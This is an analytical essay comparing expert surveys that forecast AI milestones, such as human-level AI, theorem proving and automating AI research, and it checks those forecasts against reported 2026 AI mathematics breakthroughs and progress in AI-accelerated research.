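If the database held 1,000 tasks, machines could reach the milestone while failing at 99 of them, and any single task, such as proving publishable theorems, could be among the 99. Machines also only have to outdo the median worker, and one that outdoes the median mathematician may still be unable to get its theorems into a top journal.

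A weaker rule still holds, because machines can do more than 90% of the tasks in any future where the milestone has arrived. If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, the chances that machines can do each task by then must average more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. The rule limits only the average, so a forecaster can date the hardest tasks as late as they like. It barely constrains forecasts for 22 tasks that researchers picked by hand.

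The tasks still came before the general milestone. Twenty people dated theorem proving by filling in years, and their median answer for an even chance was 20 years, or 2039. No other task had a later median. People who fill in years also give earlier dates for the general milestone than people who fill in probabilities. A regression by Zhang and colleagues implies that their wait is a little over half as long, which would put their date for the milestone at roughly 2050, about a decade after theorem proving. The answers from people who filled in probabilities are less useful for hard tasks, because the longest horizon for a task was ten years.

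Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how early people expect general AI and how early they expect the single tasks. This is surprising, because someone who expects slow progress should give late dates for everything, even without noticing any logical connection between the questions. A quarter of the people who gave years for theorems put a 50% chance at least 50 years away. If their dates for general AI were unrelated to their dates for theorems, at least half of them would have expected general AI sooner, so about one in eight of the whole group would have dated theorems after general AI. They would not be contradicting themselves, because the 90% definition of general AI need not include theorems. But HLMI does include them, so if ESPAI respondents' dates are similarly unrelated, a similar share of those respondents would be contradicting themselves.

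The test is limited because many of the 22 tasks looked only a few years away, so pessimists and optimists could not differ much on their dates.

### The 2016 answers, calculated another way

To compare their results with ESPAI's, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 dates. They drew a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter of the respondents' fitted curves. This gives a few extreme answers less influence than averaging the curves does.

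This moves HLMI from 2061 to 2058 and the best-selling novel from 2049 to 2059. The novel now comes a year after HLMI, even though HLMI implies the ability to write one, since people already write best-selling novels. But a one-year gap is effectively a tie, and only 27 people gave a date for the novel.

Taking medians in this way does not by itself create reversals. One gamma curve lies on or above another at every date only if its shape and scale are both no larger than the other's. If each person's two curves followed that order, the medians would too. The reversal must come from people whose curves cross or are in the wrong order, or from chance differences between the 27 people who dated the novel and the much larger group who dated HLMI.

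Using medians changes the result more for theorems. In 2016, 16 people answered by giving years, and their median for an even chance was 50 years. Another 15 gave probabilities, and their median was 40% within 50 years. Both medians put an even chance at 2066 or later, at least eight years after the 2058 date for HLMI, whereas ESPAI's own calculation put theorems narrowly before HLMI. By medians, then, the first edition dates a strictly implied task later than HLMI, though this rests on 31 people.

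### Do people take "every task" literally?

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey used a definition that is much easier to satisfy than ESPAI's. Under it, machines may fail at almost a tenth of tasks, need only beat the median worker, and can cost more than people. This should have produced an earlier date, but the survey's date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the "every task" question in 2016. The difference is not statistically significant.

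One explanation is that researchers read "every task" as "nearly every task". They would then imagine that HLMI still can't do some of the hardest work, and could expect machines to take over an AI researcher's job or solve a famous mathematical problem after HLMI without noticing any conflict.

There is some evidence against this. Zhang and colleagues also asked ESPAI's 2016 respondents the original strict question again. The 49 people whose answers they could match gave 2076, 16 years later than the main sample's date for the 90% version. But these people were already more sceptical than average in 2016, when they gave 2062, and the move to 2076 could be chance. To measure the effect of the wording, someone would have to give the two definitions to randomly chosen halves of one sample.

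The recontacted group also shows that one person's task dates can change a lot between surveys. Only one member of the group dated the Putnam mathematics competition by filling in years. The answer for a 50% chance was 200 years in 2016 and 5 years in 2019. Both answers apparently came from the same person, because Zhang and colleagues gave people the same tasks both times.

### Rising shares of tasks

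Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked what share of paid human tasks AI could automate then and in the future. The median answers were a little over a fifth in 2018, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

Automating 99% of tasks includes automating 90% of them, so the 99% milestone can't come first, just as HLMI can't come before a single task. Respondents are very unlikely to get this order wrong by accident, because the two milestones differ only in a number. To avoid the same mistake with HLMI and the job of AI researcher, they have to think about what "every task" includes.

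Even so, people give some inconsistent answers to ordered questions. The three probabilities that people give for one milestone are also an ordered set, and Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 of about 310 people (4%) because their probabilities fell over time. That share is a little lower than in ESPAI.

The 25-year gap between 90% and 99% is also relevant to how people read "every task". Researchers evidently expect the last few percent of tasks to take a long time when a question draws attention to them. ESPAI's FAOL question does this because it follows the question about the last occupation, but its HLMI question does not. These thresholds don't name specific tasks, so they cannot show the kind of reversal found in ESPAI.

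### Most professions

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts in early 2017. Respondents first marked whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. They then estimated when computers could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the robotics experts.

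Walsh's survey cannot show a reversal, because any one profession can fall outside "most" and the experts gave no dates for the 70 occupations. The closest thing to a contradiction would be someone who expects most professions to be automatable by 2030 but marks only a handful of occupations as at risk by 2037. Walsh instead finds that people with later dates for the general milestone tended to mark fewer occupations. The group answers are also consistent, since the AI experts marked an average of 31 of the 70 occupations, less than half, and expected "most" only decades later.

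So general and specific answers were connected in Walsh's survey but not in the 2019 one, possibly because the questions differed. Walsh's experts had just judged 70 occupations when they were asked about a milestone for professions, while the 2019 respondents dated a few tasks, some of them games, alongside a milestone for the whole economy.

Walsh's result also casts some doubt on the idea that thinking about jobs is enough to push the general date far into the future. These experts had thought about 70 jobs, and their date was still 77 years earlier than the one ESPAI's respondents had given for FAOL a few months before. The remaining possible explanation is that FAOL covers *all* occupations. The comparison is loose, because Walsh's experts chose from a short list of years and were asked about machines that only match a typical person.

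### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected monthly forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons, so their answers should be more considered than those in ESPAI.

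In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the general milestone is an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour and still qualify. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065.

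These dates assume that the milestone arrives at all, so comparing them with other forecasts requires multiplying their probabilities by 0.8, the estimated chance that it does. The chance by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Linear interpolation between the published points gives an overall chance of 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians of separate answers.

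The panel had made forecasts on the Millennium Prize problems about eight months earlier. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040.

| By the year | Millennium Prize problem, with AI solving or assisting (2025) | General AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | – |
| 2039 or 2040 | 60% | 20% |
| 2050 | – | 40% |
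| 2065 | – | 60% |

At the only date both forecasts cover, the mathematical problem is forecast to be three times as likely as general AI. ESPAI's 2023 respondents expected the opposite order, with general AI three years before the mathematical problem.

The questions are too different for this to count as a disagreement. In the LEAP question, AI need only assist, provided that expert mathematicians would call its part "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI", which makes the date earlier than one for an unaided solution. The definition of "solved" makes the date later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland points out that the Clay Mathematics Institute must accept the solution, which it does only two years or more after publication. Mayland put the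 chance for 2027 at 2% mainly for this reason.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that panel members interpreted the question in different ways. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those with low forecasts took "substantially assist" more strictly. As with HLMI, this kind of general AI would not necessarily solve a Millennium Prize problem.

The 2026 survey allows a fairer comparison, because the same people forecast both general AI and AI's performance on long software tasks. They gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Software is non-physical work, so this should come before general AI or not long after it, and the experts expected it at least 20 years before general AI.

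Another pair of LEAP results is probably consistent, though it looks like a reversal. In 2025 the average expert put 23% on a "rapid" scenario for 2030 that roughly matches what the leaders of AI companies predict. In 2026 the panel's answers implied only about a 20% chance of general AI by 2039. But the 23% comes from a question about which of three scenarios panel members will say is closest to 2030, and that year could be closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" without general AI.

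The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres. It gives no date for automating the job of AI researcher, so there is no date for that job to compare with forecasts of human-level AI.

Comparing LEAP's date of about 2057 with ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI also cannot establish a reversal. ESPAI's milestone has the earlier date even though it is more demanding, with physical tasks included and a lower cost limit. But different people gave the two dates, more than two years apart, and LEAP's experts had to guess when most of their colleagues would agree.

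### How far the other surveys can test the pattern

| Survey | General milestone | Specific items | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main sample | More than 90% of tasks | 22 tasks | No strict one possible; typical answers put the tasks first |
| Zhang and colleagues, recontacted group | Every task | Tasks each person had dated in 2016 | Possible; too few answers per task to judge |
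| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 90% and 99% of tasks | None | Possible only between the thresholds; none in the medians |
| Walsh | Most professions | 70 occupations, without dates | Not possible |
| LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks in each non-physical occupation | Millennium Prize problem, long software tasks | No strict one possible; both items come first |

These surveys show no clear reversals, but that is weak evidence that ESPAI is unusual. Only the recontacted group gave dates for both single tasks and a milestone that strictly implies them. Forty-one of its members dated up to three tasks each, so at most 123 pairs of answers could contain a contradiction. Those pairs could show whether contradictions are common, but not which tasks produce them. None of these surveys asked for dates for single jobs, where ESPAI's reversals are largest.

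## The order in which the milestones are arriving

In 2023 the group forecast put three items after HLMI: solving a famous open problem in mathematics, automating the surgeon's job and automating the AI researcher's job. It put publishable theorems only two years before HLMI. By December 2026 AI had solved famous open problems, but HLMI had not arrived, because machines still could not do a surgeon's or an electrician's work better and more cheaply than people.

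### Famous open problems

The 2023 forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem by about 2050. The date was no earlier in the next edition, from December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives that survey's median estimate as about 2054, though a median may differ a little from the group forecast.

On 8 September 2026, less than two years after that survey, the AI company OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize problems that were still open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, and their proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

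The survey item requires a machine to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans". The list condition is met, since OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The condition about human input is harder to judge, because Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents in the same sentence as autonomous and as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

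*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains what that direction involved. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and prompted them with the new result. Staff later used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful findings and passed these to the other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start.

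If the milestone is read literally, all this is more input from humans. But the follow-up prompts drew on what the agents had already found, so the staff seem to have managed the work and contributed little mathematics. The result would therefore count for someone who wants to know whether AI can do the mathematics, though not for someone who insists on the exact wording.

Scientific American raises a different objection. The proof relies on an external force acting on the fluid, and many experts imagine the problem without one. However, the official problem statement allows the force, and the survey item does not require the Clay Mathematics Institute to award its prize.

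The Riemann hypothesis is more famous but fits the item less well. It concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof checkers.

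Alpöge chose the approach and worked alongside Claude for weeks, which is much more input than typing in the question. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes bringing together two ideas from a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The steps that led to the proof took about six weeks.

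OpenAI's release of 6 October, which came between these two proofs, matches the wording best. It consists of 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 (about 234) as fully solved, with special cases solved for another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. So for most of these problems, a machine received a question from a list and worked on it without further help.

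The average problem in the release is less famous than a Millennium Prize problem, but Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems in an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. One paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970 but had not managed to settle this one.

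The item therefore arrived in autumn 2026. Using a different one of the three events would shift the date by only weeks, and the choice matters even less because the survey's standard of feasibility is lenient.

### Theorems for top journals

The separate item on theorems is more demanding, because the machine must think of publishable theorems as well as prove them "routinely and autonomously". The 2023 forecast put this in 2045.

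The October release comes close to satisfying "routinely". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription product for heavy users. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried, but mathematicians also fail at most open problems, and a lab can try thousands of them at this price.

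Many of the results also seem good enough for top journals. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". He recognises a technique from his own papers in both, although the two problems have almost nothing in common. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others because of mistakes. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

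There is least evidence about generating the theorems. People had already posed the problems in the October release, so the model only had to find out whether each statement was true and prove the answer. A mathematician who writes for a top journal usually also has to find a statement worth proving.

At least one model has proved a new theorem that nobody asked for, though a single unplanned result falls short of doing so routinely. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but its work contained a different new theorem, which the company calls an "unintended byproduct". Claude also offered to write the theorem up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then worked out how the theorem related to earlier research.

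Still, the item requires only that a leading lab could build such a system within a year. A lab could have a model propose thousands of statements, try to prove them all and keep the ones it proves. The hard part would be choosing the ones that editors find interesting. A lab could probably do this by the end of 2027 and may well be able to already, but nobody has shown it yet. Even if it took several years longer, the forecast would still be far too late.

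### The AI researcher's job

AI has not automated the job of AI researcher, but it already does enough of the work to speed up the field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the contributions multiply, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, arrive at the same figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November 2026 was below 4% even under their most aggressive model.

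Progress that is 1.7 times as fast is still far from what the survey item describes, because the survey counts a job as automatable only when machines do it unaided. A lab that works much faster with AI may still depend on people to choose projects and notice when an experiment is misleading. To forecast when machines will take over that remaining work, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of dating their "Superhuman AI Researcher", a milestone defined by comparing whole research staffs.

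| What the method extends or assumes | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All of the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. Before this update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

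The 2023 survey's date for the AI researcher lies between 2053 and 2116. Even if the newer forecast is 25 years too early, its milestone would still arrive before 2053. The definitions do not explain a difference of this size. The AI Futures Project compares machines with the best researchers in the world, which should make its milestone harder to reach than the survey's, although it specifies less about cost. A system that could replace a whole research staff could presumably also write a good machine-learning paper from a one-sentence question. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents dated that task to 2042.

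The 2027 date warrants caution because the estimate of the speed-up covers only one company, the methods mostly extend recent trends, and the forecast moved by more than a year in three months. However, the same group's record is fairly good. Todd, relying on the group's own tally, writes that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of recent years. Most of the other forecasts that Todd scored were too slow. For example, most forecasters expected the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

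Lifland and colleagues also reverse the survey's order. They expect an automated AI researcher to come first, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In their model, automated research speeds up progress toward the other milestones. The survey's respondents put AI research near the end, among the jobs that have to wait for other advances.

### Surgeons

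Surgery is much further from the survey's standard. In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the duct and the artery, one stage of a gallbladder removal, on eight pig gallbladders without human help. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or bleeding, and it was slower than a human surgeon.

The survey asks about the whole job, including emergencies and many different procedures on living patients. Performing one stage of one operation on dead tissue shows that a robot can learn delicate movements from demonstrations, but it gives little evidence about the rest of the work.

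Surgery could also make the survey's order look right. Suppose AI can do all white-collar work by 2028 and robots cannot replace surgeons until 2040. HLMI would not have arrived in 2028, because its definition includes manual tasks. But people who think of "every task" as mental work would say that HLMI arrived then, before robots replaced surgeons, which is the order in the 2023 forecast.

### What an early arrival shows

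A famous problem was solved three years after the 2023 forecast, which had predicted 27. The solution also came before HLMI, although the forecast had put HLMI first. Nobody could have known from the wording alone that this order was wrong, because HLMI strictly implies that AI can produce publishable theorems, but not that it can solve a famous problem.

The respondents may have been reasonable even though their date was wrong. An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance for 2026, and almost everyone else expected the breakthroughs later too. Mowshowitz shows that the forecasting site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world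 events, gave only a 10% chance of another Millennium problem falling before the end of 2026. These forecasters made the same mistake about mathematics, though they did not have to reconcile their forecasts with a date for HLMI.

Events therefore can't show how many respondents contradicted themselves. The table shows three invented researchers who gave dates for both publishable theorems and HLMI, in a scenario where the theorem milestone arrives in about 2027.

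| | Theorems | HLMI | Accuracy of the theorem date | The two dates together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 2045 | 2080 | Far too late | Consistent |
| Researcher B | 2045 | 2040 | Far too late | Contradictory |
| Researcher C | 2027 | 2025 | About right | Contradictory |

Researchers A and B made the same error about theorems, but only B's dates contradict each other. Researcher C was almost exactly right about theorems but still gave dates that cannot both be right. Telling these cases apart requires each researcher's pair of answers from the survey data.

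The early solutions also don't support 2047 as the date for HLMI, because any year after 2026 would put HLMI after the famous problem. Whether mathematics should change anyone's date for HLMI depends on how far AI's mathematical ability carries over to other work. Williams suggests that it may not carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

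A computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, whereas a failed operation harms a patient. AI may therefore master testable work quickly and manual work slowly. If automated researchers soon speed up robotics as well, the 2047 forecast for HLMI is probably much too late. If robots need decades of practice in the physical world, it could be about right or even too early. HLMI requires AI to do every task, including those it masters last, so progress in surgery and other manual work is better evidence of when HLMI will arrive than further theorems would be.
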